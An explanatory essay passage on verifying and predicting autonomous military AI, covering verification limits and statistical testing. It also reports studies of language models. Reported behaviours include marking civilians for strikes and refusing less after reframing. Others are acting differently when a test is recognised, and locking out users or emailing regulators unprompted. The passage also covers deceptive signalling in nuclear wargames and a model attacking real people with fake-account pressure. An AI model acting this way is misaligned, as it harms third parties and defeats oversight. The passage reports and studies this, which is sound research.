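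A time limit has a similar effect. If the rule covers only the first million steps of a run, the inspector can run the program for a million steps and see whether it follows the rule. Pérez-Acle proves that an inspector who is always right can do little better, because for some programs any correct check takes essentially as long as the run itself. Each check also covers only one run, and a patrol ship could receive an enormous number of different combinations of radar data and messages, each of which would need its own run.

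Englert and colleagues worried that governments would misuse their result to excuse a robot's war crime as "an unfortunate yet *provably* unavoidable exception". That would be a bad excuse because, despite the theorem, people can still refuse to deploy a robot whose behaviour they cannot establish, even if that means rejecting some robots that would have been safe.

### Passamonti's argument that machines cannot be moral

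Passamonti (2024), in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, goes much further, using the halting problem to argue that machines that learn their moral principles from examples are not moral agents. He argues that a moral agent must be able to reach a new decision in every situation and within the time available. By the halting problem, he argues, nobody could build a "Moral Checking Machine" that determines in advance whether such a machine will reach a decision or calculate forever, so nobody can guarantee that it will always decide.

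His example is a military drone on its way to destroy aircraft at an enemy base. It has learned commitments to destroy military targets, minimise collateral damage and respect international law. Just before the strike, civilians gather near the target, apparently as human shields. The drone starts to reconsider. If its calculation never ends, it carries out its earlier decision and hits the base without deciding to kill the civilians.

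Passamonti contrasts the drone with a human operator, who he says would always decide, even if only to continue. He gives no proof of this, and people do freeze under pressure or run out of time. If human reasoning is a form of computation, the halting problem applies to it too, and nobody could build a general checker for human decisions either. If it is not, Passamonti needs a separate argument to show what people can do that a computer cannot, because the halting problem does not establish this.

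The drone's failure also has an ordinary engineering solution. Its designers could give it two seconds to reconsider and make it abort the strike if it has not finished by then. The drone would always do something definite, and the default would spare the civilians. Its decisions could still be bad, but Passamonti's argument is about whether it decides at all.

Passamonti's focus on learned principles is odd for the same reason. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of weights. Many of them perform a fixed number of calculations for each output, so they always finish, whereas hand-written rules can contain endless loops. Passamonti is right that people find it hard to understand what a learned system will do in an unfamiliar situation, but that would be true even if every program were certain to halt.

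### Programs that come with proofs

Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by computer, that a program meets a written specification. The manufacturer writes the program so that a proof is possible and supplies the proof with it. This avoids the halting problem, because an inspector only has to check the proof rather than analyse an arbitrary program. Finding a proof can take years, but checking one is a mechanical process that always finishes.

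Englert and colleagues recommended requiring producers of autonomous weapons to submit a specification, the software and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. They would still prefer that nobody build the weapons.

Pérez-Acle proves that any set of checkable rules that never approves an unsafe program must also fail to approve some safe ones, including one not much longer than the rules. A navy can accept this limit because it needs only one ship design that passes.

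The best-known success is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls what a computer's other programs can do. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what its specification requires. The proof took years, but AI may reduce the work involved. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) uses language models to write proofs for seL4. Other tools have automatically proved that certain routines in Windows device drivers always finish, which solves the halting problem for those routines.

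Arkin's ethical governor would suit this approach. Suppose its final step takes 20 true-or-false statements, such as "the target is near a hospital", and permits or blocks the shot. A computer could check all 1,048,576 possible combinations in moments. Engineers could then prove that the governor never permits a shot when the hospital statement is true. Like Arkin's simulations, the proof would be useful only if the statements were accurate, and a neural network analysing camera images would probably produce them.

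### Verifying neural networks

A common type of artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the neuron is on and outputs the sum; otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off neurons, the network's output is a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2^300 such patterns, or about 2 × 10^90.

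In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that checking networks of this kind is NP-complete. Every known method for solving NP-complete problems can take exponentially longer as the problem grows. Katz's team also built a tool that avoided trying most of the patterns. They used it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 neurons and five inputs. Some of the original checks took days, and others never finished.

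The best current tools start with a range of possible inputs and calculate, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that is certain to contain its true value. If the final range satisfies the specification, that proves the network meets it for all those inputs. Often the range is too wide to prove this. For example, suppose two neurons always carry the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a third subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a tool that doesn't record that the two numbers are equal calculates a range from −1 to 1. When the final range is too wide, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

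An annual competition measures progress. The 2025 edition, reported by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had 16 main sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 24, containing 3,373 problems in all, and the winning tool solved 3,164 of them, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Solving a problem means either proving the specification or finding an input that violates it. The winner's results on five of the sets show how uneven this progress is:

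| Network | Number of weights | Problems solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | about 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Checking the ACAS Xu networks took days in 2017 and now takes at most about two minutes per problem. For 47 of the 186 problems, checking found a counterexample, so the network did not have the property being tested.

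Size is not the only difficulty, since the winner did better on a network with 138 million weights than on one with 76,000. In the 18 problems for the large network, the tools had to determine whether changing some or all of the pixels in a particular image within set limits could change the network's answer. The vision transformers are harder partly because they use the more complicated design behind today's language models. Their creators made them shallow and narrow to make verification easier, and they classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

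A lower-ranked tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the organisers penalised ten of its answers on other problems, and the transformer set may not expose a tool that wrongly reports a proof, as its creators warn. Verifiers have bugs like other programs, and even the winner received one penalty.

The safeNLP problems are the closest to the case of a robot that reads orders. One of the two classifiers detects whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes those numbers as input.

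*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by testing GPT-2, a complete language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. It tests whether the model's choice of next token (a word or part of a word) stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input text. At the main size of change, the method certified that the choice would stay the same for 40% of the samples. These certificates are not full proofs, because they rely on a safety margin that the researchers enlarged until random sampling found no more wrong certificates. Today's leading language models are often thousands of times larger than GPT-2, and a robot's decision to refuse an order could depend on hundreds of tokens.

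### Why "acts ethically" is not a specification

Even if these tools became powerful enough to handle the language model on the patrol ship, the navy would still need to write down what it wanted to prove. A specification has to refer to the program's inputs or outputs, as "Never send a firing command without a valid authorisation code" does. "Never start a war" refers to events outside the program. Turning it into a specification would require a mathematical model of the foreign navy and its government, and the proof would be only as reliable as that model.

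It is harder still to prove that a ship "acts ethically", because people disagree about what that requires. Passamonti cites work by Wendell Wallach and Shannon Vallor, who found that designers state the duties in rule-based systems so broadly that people can dispute how to apply them. Designers may be able to prove that the ship follows a narrower rule, such as "never fire first", but this does not prove that the rule is right, since the ship will also hold fire when a first shot would have saved a crew.

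"Acts ethically" has no precise meaning to check, which is a different problem from undecidability. An undecidable property such as "never refuses an order" is precise, but no procedure can check it for every robot.

Researchers who verify image classifiers face a milder version of this difficulty, because nobody can write a formula for what a hospital looks like. They instead take an image that people have already labelled and try to prove that the network gives the same answer when the image changes slightly. Engineers could try the same with ethics by taking a case on which everyone agrees, such as the house full of children, and trying to prove that the robot still refuses when the sensor readings vary slightly.

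This would be worth having, but it would not cover cases unlike those people had already judged. It could also require the wrong behaviour, because a small change in the facts sometimes should change the answer. In the earlier calculation for the patrol ship, the tipping point was a 5.2% chance that firing would start a war, so a ship that counts expected deaths should refuse at 5.3% and fire at 5.1%. A ship proved to give the same answer at both would be wrong in one of the two cases.

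## Why testing and known principles do not reveal what a robot will do

Even without a proof of what a ship will do, a navy's engineers can try to predict it by studying the ship's program and principles and by counting how often it disobeys in simulated crises. These methods leave much uncertain about a ship that runs on a language model, though they work well on simple machines.

### Programs that nobody knows in full

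Teams now write programs with millions of lines, and no member knows all of them. Parts of a large program may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested, so nobody can predict the effect of a command with absolute certainty. Lin and colleagues say the common belief that a robot will do only what somebody programmed it to do is outdated, because it comes from a time when one person could write and understand a whole program.

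The number of possible interactions grows quickly with the number of components. Software with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. Suppose one team on the patrol ship writes a rule that the ship must ask for confirmation whenever the sender's authority is uncertain, and another team's code marks authority as uncertain whenever the satellite link is down. Both rules are sensible, but together they make the ship query every order that arrives by ordinary radio while an enemy jams the satellite, and its commander might easily mistake this for a moral objection.

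Lin and colleagues cite a semi-autonomous cannon that malfunctioned in October 2007 and killed nine South African soldiers on its own side. They also cite a fallen tree that set off a chain of computer-initiated blackouts in 2003, affecting tens of millions of people in the US and Canada.

But no one expects "absolute certainty" of a bridge, and neither failure resembled disobedience on principle. A bug might make a ship stall or shoot at the wrong thing, but it is much less likely to make a ship work out that a war is coming and take coherent steps to prevent it. If a robot ever does that, the behaviour will more probably come from something it learned.

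### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Lin and colleagues think designers cannot predict what a robot will learn, because if they could, they would program the robot that way and skip the learning. This is a little too strong. Engineers can predict that a well-trained image classifier will recognise most hospitals, even though none of them could write the rule it uses. Similarly, a language model's developers can be fairly confident that it will refuse an order to shoot children, but they are much less able to predict which other orders it will refuse.

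Training can also produce behaviour that designers tried to exclude. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a bank whose mortgage software has no access to applicants' race but still rejects Black applicants more often. If the software is a decision tree (a readable sequence of questions), an auditor may discover that it uses applicants' addresses, but if it is a complicated neural network, finding the reason may be nearly impossible.

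Something similar could happen to the patrol ship. Historians probably write more about officers who refused disastrous orders than about officers who refused good ones. A model trained on their books might overrate refusal, even if no developer intended it. This is conjecture, but nobody could rule it out by reading the model's weights.

### Knowing the goal but not the move

Designers who are sure of a robot's principles would still find it difficult to predict its actions from them, as chess shows. To build Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, programmers had to give up predicting its individual moves. Bostrom and Yudkowsky explain that there are far too many chess positions to program a move for each, and that a program limited to moves its makers thought of would have played no better than they did. The programmers could still be confident that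 Deep Blue's moves would tend to lead to a win.

According to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, engineers who inspected the design of a general AI that acts ethically might verify that it was searching for solutions people would call ethical, but they could not predict which solution it would find. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this is an awkward position, and compare it to that of an engineer who promises that an aeroplane is very safe but has no idea whether it will flap its wings or fill itself with helium.

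Suppose the navy has somehow established that its patrol ship tries to minimise deaths. The ship could still fire, refuse to fire or warn the foreign vessel, depending on how many deaths it expects each action to cause. A commander who knows the principle still doesn't know which of these to prepare for.

The patrol ship is harder to predict than Deep Blue. The rules of chess define a win exactly and limit each player to a few dozen legal moves in most positions. Deep Blue's makers could also have it play many games and count the wins. Above all, they could rely on the result because the program was better than they were at working out where a move would lead. Nobody has shown that any program is better than its makers at forecasting wars. A ship that forecasts badly could start a war by acting to prevent one. The navy could then predict neither the ship's actions nor their results.

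People also have a reason to want predictable actions even from a machine with excellent judgement. Bostrom and Yudkowsky note that judges follow precedent, even where a fresh decision might be better, partly so that people can write contracts knowing how courts will treat them. Naval officers similarly make plans that depend on one another, so they might reasonably prefer a ship that makes slightly worse but predictable decisions.

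### What 3,000 clean tests establish

Testing does not require understanding the program. The navy gives the ship simulated crises and records what it does. Suppose the navy runs 3,000 simulations and the ship obeys every time.

Let *p* be the chance that the ship overrides its commander in any one crisis, and suppose the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no override in *n* tests is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

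(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, tests would show no overrides less than 5% of the time. For 3,000 tests, the bound is one override per 1,000 decisions. At that rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 such decisions a year would average ten overrides a year.

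| Tests with no override | Upper bound on the rate | Overrides a year in 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.05 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero. The clean record is consistent with both a ship that never disobeys and one that disobeys ten times a year.

Aviation engineers encountered this problem long ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered software that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy continuously would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a single failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years.

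Fixing bugs during testing does not help enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Bev Littlewood also found, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that people can scientifically justify claims of only "relatively modest" reliability.

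A navy could object that its ship is nothing like the autopilot in these calculations, which handles ten inputs a second, because an order to fire first in peacetime might come once in a decade. This is a good objection, and Butler and Finelli's arithmetic supports it. If a system receives only one input a month and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, they can reach the same target in 16 days. A patrol ship's crises would take longer to simulate, but at one minute each, 100 computers could run 30,000 of them in five hours.

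The hard part of testing is judging the ship's answers. Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. A navy that wants no overrides can count them, but if it wants the ship to refuse criminal orders and obey the rest, somebody has to judge each case. At half an hour per case, 30,000 cases would take one officer more than seven years of full-time work, and a second officer would disagree with some of the first one's judgments.

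### Simulated crises and real ones

The 3/*n* bound also holds only if the simulated crises resemble a random sample of all the crises the navy's ships will ever face. The navy cannot take such a sample, because most of those crises have not happened yet.

Its staff would instead write scenarios based on what they could already imagine, as people tend to do, and would probably reuse them. If the 3,000 tests are 100 small variations on each of 30 scenarios, and the ship's decision depends mainly on the scenario, the navy has in effect run about 30 tests. The upper bound on the override rate is then closer to one in ten than one in 1,000.

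A real crisis would also involve an opponent who wants the ship to make a mistake. Bostrom and Yudkowsky point out that luggage scanners must work even when someone is looking for a shape that hides a pistol from the software. A foreign navy could likewise look for whatever makes the patrol ship refuse. It might put civilians on deck, or broadcast a false offer of talks just before it attacks. A refusal that never occurred in 3,000 ordinary tests could then happen every time.

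Lin and colleagues call a related difficulty the "first-generation" problem: people will not know exactly which mistakes autonomous robots make until the robots have made them. AI developers have some experience of this. Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety) raised the company's assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests.

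A partial remedy would be to install the software on crewed warships and feed it the real radar data and messages. It would control nothing, but designers could record what it would have done. This would remove the difference between simulated and real inputs, but most of the data would come from uneventful patrols, and no navy has 3,000 real crises to learn from.

### A fleet of identical copies

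With robots, an average of ten overrides a year could mean ten separate incidents each year, or several years with none and then one day on which every ship refuses.

Suppose each ship has a 1% chance of refusing a certain order. If the ships' decisions are independent, sending two reduces the chance that both refuse to one in 10,000. If they run the same program on the same data and the program contains no randomness, the second ship does whatever the first one does, and the chance stays at one in 100. For a fleet of 20 ships, the difference is enormous:

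| | Independent decisions | Identical decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of refusals | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Chance that at least one ship refuses | 18% | 1% |
| Chance that all 20 refuse | 1 in 10^40 | 1% |

Real ships would fall somewhere in between. Each would have its own view of the sea, and developers often add randomness to a language model's choice of words. But all of them might receive the same order, intelligence summary and news of a collapsing peace conference. If one of those caused the refusal, the ships' different radar pictures would hardly affect whether they refused.

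Ships from different manufacturers may still fail in the same situations, so buying from several would help less than one might hope. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. People tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. Language models from different companies may share weaknesses too, since they learn from much of the same text.

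Testers could also miss joint failures. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. Engineers could test for 100 years without seeing a joint failure, wrongly conclude that the versions fail independently, and underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of about 1,000.

Identical robots could all refuse an order within a second, without exchanging a message. Human soldiers differ in upbringing, fear and loyalty, so when they hear the same order, usually some obey and some do not. Whole units have mutinied, but soldiers generally have to talk to one another first, which takes time and gives officers a chance to notice.

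This also makes refusal much more effective at stopping a war. In the earlier calculation, the patrol ship's refusal prevented only 248 expected deaths, because the commander could turn to a crewed ship that would probably fire. If that ship were another copy of the robot and also refused, the refusals would prevent 2,480. But if refusing were a mistake, the navy would lose its whole robotic fleet just when it needed it.

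### Models that recognise a test

So far we have assumed that the ship behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. That is true of Arkin's ethical governor, which computes its answer from a fixed list of statements. But a language model may recognise that it is in a test (evaluation awareness) and change its behaviour.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They gave each model 746 records of conversations and coding work, some from tests and some from real use, and asked it which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than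 its predecessors.

These scores show what models can do when somebody asks. They do not show how often a model considers the question unprompted, or whether it acts on the answer. Developers' system cards offer some evidence on that:

- In 2025, the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over the course of its training, according to the system card that Li and colleagues cite.
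- In June 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned it significantly more than earlier models. The model's internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but the effects on its behaviour were "only modest".
- In November 2026, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 32%, 35% and 36%.

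The LessWrong contributor cheema (2026) cites the Mythos figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that the system card gives almost no indication of how, or how much, the awareness changed the model's behaviour. A navy would need a measurement of that effect more than any other figure.

A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark. The line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative, and the experiment measured cheating rather than disobedience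 to a commander.

Awareness of being tested can improve or worsen a model's behaviour. According to Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned about being tested. In 2026, Google DeepMind researchers found that Gemini acted less ethically when it took a scenario for a puzzle or a challenge to its abilities.

This weakens the statistical bound. Suppose the patrol ship's model recognises 43% of the 3,000 simulated crises as tests and obeys in those cases only because it recognises them. The navy then has 1,710 informative tests, and the bound rises from ten overrides a year to about 18. That might be tolerable if the remaining tests were a fair sample. But a model is probably most likely to recognise dramatic scenarios, such as an order to start a war, so the remaining tests could be mostly routine patrols.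 If the model recognised every test, its obedience in all 3,000 would be compatible with any rate of disobedience at sea.

The navy also cannot simply multiply its result by a correction factor. If Fable's fivefold difference applied to overrides, the bound would rise from ten a year to about 50. For a model that behaves like Gemini in the puzzle scenarios, the correction might lower the bound instead.

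Researchers have tried to directly suppress models' awareness of being tested. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which altering the internal signals associated with this awareness changed how models behaved on safety tests. A navy with full access to its ship's model could do the same, but it would then be testing an altered model. Recording the software's decisions aboard crewed ships would avoid this problem because the data would come from real operations.

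A model could also make the opposite mistake and take a real order for a test. A sudden order to fire on a foreign vessel in a disputed strait sounds like something a tester would invent. The model might refuse because it inferred that refusal was the right answer, or fire because it concluded that the ship and crew weren't real.

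## How current AI models behave when they face wrongdoing or war

Experiments have each tested language models on one part of what the patrol ship would have to do. In these experiments, models marked targets in aerial images, came across crimes while doing office work, or played the leaders of nuclear powers. This is the nearest evidence because nobody has reported putting a language model in charge of a warship and ordering it to start a war.

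### Finding targets in aerial images

The most relevant test of refusal comes from Vals AI, a company that evaluates models. Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov describe it in the company's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026). Vals AI tested 14 commercial models from eight developers, according to EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026).

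For the first exercise, Jaff and Ozerov built a 3D scene of a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, with soldiers and armoured vehicles as well as civilians, journalists, medics and ambulances. They saved images from almost 200 camera positions. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ выбирает мирных жителей для ударов* that they used a neural network to make the images look like real drone footage. Each model had to mark all the visible military targets.

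In *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), every model marked targets in at least some trials. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target in 71% of trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 36%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in only 6%. When the researchers presented the same task differently, Sonnet 5.5's rate rose to 82% and GPT-6 Astra's to 92%.

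These rates count any target, including those a military would want a model to mark, such as an enemy tank. They measure willingness to help with targeting, so a high rate is not in itself a sign of bad judgement. It is worse that models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as well. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) proposes measures that separate willingness to help with targeting from willingness to harm civilians. He has models fight a simulated conflict over several turns and records how often they choose civilian targets, how often they choose targets with both civilian and military uses, and how many civilian casualties they tolerate.

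In Vals AI's second exercise, a model reported whether it could see anyone in surveillance drone images. Each time it reported a person, a simulated strike followed, and the next image showed the dead and wounded. Most models continued the task. GPT-6 Astra completed all 30 locations in one run, and 20 of its reports led to a picture of the aftermath. In its reasoning about one such picture, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted "a scene with casualties" and decided that this was fine.

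Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused to continue. In one sequence that Antipov describes, it stopped after eight strikes, whose victims included children, aid workers and a surrendering soldier. Nobody had told it what its reports were for, but it had worked out that they were leading to the attacks. For that reason, this is the closest any model in the study came to the robot outside the house. In one scenario the model refused to continue in about 90% of sequences, but this fell to about 20% when the researchers presented the images differently.

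In the third exercise, Vals AI asked the models to mark and prioritise targets in real satellite images of Minab in Iran, where a primary school stands beside a military complex. The images dated from 2024 and 2025, when a fence had already separated the two for several years. A US strike hit the school in February 2026 and killed more than 150 civilians, most of them children. Vals AI ran 32 trials of each version of the task.

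| Test | Model | Task as first presented | Task presented differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked at least one target in drone images | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| Marked the school in satellite images | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 72% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 28% |
| | GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 41% |
| | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 34% |

The change made little difference to Opus 5.5, which marked the school in 22 trials the first time and 23 the second, but it made a large difference to the OpenAI models. An inspector who had seen only the first column, where the OpenAI models never marked the school, could have used the 3/*n* rule to put an upper bound of about 9% on how often they would mark it. That bound was valid for the first version of the task but far too low for the second.

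Newer models were not always better. The older Claude Opus 4.6 marked the school in only 6% of trials, though the rate alone doesn't show whether it recognised the school more often or refused more often. The samples are also small. With 32 trials, a measured rate of 69% is compatible with a true rate between about 51% and 82%.

Vals AI did not measure how accurately the models found targets or whether their answers complied with the laws of war. It also didn't ask them to decide on a strike, because models usually refuse to do that. If the patrol ship's builders used an off-the-shelf model, the ship might well refuse to fire, but it would probably also refuse when a shot was lawful and necessary. A commander would learn nothing about the ethics of a particular war from the ship's refusal if it would refuse in any war.

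### Models that reported the people they worked for

The models in Vals AI's test could stop helping, but they had no way to warn anyone. Anthropic had already tested a model with more tools. Its system card for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes tests in which the model's users were doing something seriously wrong. The model had access to a command line, a text interface for controlling a computer, and had been given an instruction like "take initiative". Under these conditions, it frequently locked users out of their systems or sent evidence to journalists and the police.

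In one example, the model worked for a fictional drug company. Its instructions were to act boldly in service of its values and follow its conscience. When it found signs that the company planned to falsify safety data from a clinical trial, it emailed the US Food and Drug Administration, although nobody had asked it to contact a regulator.

Of the published evidence on current models, this comes closest to a machine that intervenes on ethical grounds. Locking a user out of a computer is a small version of disabling a ship's weapons, and emailing a regulator resembles the patrol ship's radio warning. But the company and its crimes were invented, and Anthropic gave no rate beyond "frequently". It said earlier models had done the same, though less readily. It also thought such action might be appropriate in principle, but warned that a model with incomplete or misleading information could intervene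 wrongly.

The prompt seems to have mattered a great deal. Even a navy that would never tell a ship to follow its conscience might tell it to use its initiative when orders no longer fit the situation, as many armed forces teach their officers to do. That instruction could help a patrol ship cope with a broken radio link, but it might also make the ship more likely to intervene against its own side. Nobody has tested this on a ship.

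Agrawal and colleagues tested the behaviour more systematically in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (2025). They gave models from several developers ordinary tasks that contained evidence of misconduct, and recorded whether the models reported it to outsiders. The reporting rate varied widely between families of models. It rose substantially when the instructions nudged the model to act morally. It fell when the task was more complex, and when the model had more tools and a detailed procedure to follow, and so had something obvious to do other than report.

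The effect of the moral nudge complicates the case for giving a robot written ethical principles. Principles that might make it refuse a criminal order might also make it more likely to act without authorization. The effect of the detailed procedure is more encouraging for a navy, since a warship would have plenty of procedures, and one could explain how to object to an order.

Models have also sometimes tried to report harmless conduct. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that uses one model to test another, and tried it on 14 leading models. Some models tried to report a company even in scenarios where its supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the story's pattern may have influenced the models more than any consistent aim of reducing harm.

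An order to fire first in a disputed strait resembles a story about a disastrous war, whatever the facts are. If the patrol ship's model reacts to that resemblance, it might intervene to stop a justified shot. It might also miss a war that began with a routine-looking change to a patrol schedule.

### Nuclear crises played by language models

Researchers have also let models make decisions about war. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models available at the time run eight fictional countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a US-China crisis scenario. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers framed the scenario.

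Those models are long out of date, and most of the early studies asked for single decisions or used very simple payoffs. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used longer games in which three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each played the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for 21 games in total.

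A turn worked as follows:

1. The model assessed the situation, its own abilities and its opponent's intentions.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move and stated how confident it was.
3. It chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

Both sides chose their actions at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from total surrender through diplomacy and conventional fighting to all-out nuclear war. The models received only verbal descriptions of these actions, without numbers showing their severity. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one and told only that model about the change.

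No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. At most, models reduced the level of violence. In a commentary for King's College London, Payne wrote that almost all the games involved battlefield nuclear weapons and that three-quarters reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. He found little sign of horror at the prospect. Another King's College London article described GPT-5.2 as a partial exception because it limited some strikes to military targets away from cities.

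The models were playing heads of state and had nobody above them to disobey, so the games could not show whether they would disobey orders to prevent a war. The games did test whether the models judged a war worth avoiding even at some cost, a judgement the patrol ship would need first. Payne's models showed very little of it. On this evidence, a ship that made its own decisions about war might be more likely to start one than to prevent one.

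These games are limited evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis. Every game ended with a winner, and a model that treats a crisis as a contest has a reason to escalate that a real government would not have. The models may also have assumed that nobody would die, which makes them a poor comparison to Asaro's nuclear trainees, who did not know they were in a simulation.

The effect of deadlines may be the most useful result for a navy. GPT-5.2 was passive in games with no stated time limit and lost all four that it played against the other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight, and Payne describes it as willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it would otherwise lose in the time left. Claude Sonnet 4 did better without a deadline, winning every open-ended game but only a third of those with a time limit.

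A dozen games per model is a small sample, and winning is only loosely related to aggression. Still, suppose a navy tested its patrol ship in crises with no time limit and found it restrained. At sea, the ship would have only a few minutes before the foreign vessel left weapons range. The tests would not have shown how the ship behaves under that deadline, and the navy would not have realised that time mattered.

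Payne's models sometimes signalled peaceful intentions while preparing to attack. Bluffing was legitimate in the game, and human leaders do it too. But it is a problem for a commander who relies on the ship to report what it is about to do, because a model's announced intention may be part of its strategy.

### Calling an attack harmful and attacking anyway

Asking a model what it will do can be a very poor way to predict its behavior, as an incident in July 2026 showed. It took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

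UK AISI gave several models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In ten runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that nine of these were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. These figures imply one such case in the 79 runs with other models.

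In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, then recreated the exercise in a simulation to find out why this had happened. They had the model do the task and, separately, asked it what the task allowed. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme.

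Telling the model that its target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). If the model had attacked only because it mistakenly believed everything was simulated, correcting that belief should have reduced the rate, so the belief cannot be the whole explanation.

Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of the exercise to reach a goal its testers had set, not to act on a principle. A military robot could similarly attack an off-limits target to complete its mission, which seems at least as likely as disobeying orders to prevent a war. Observers might find the two hard to tell apart at first, since in both cases the robot does something nobody ordered and may give a respectable-sounding reason.

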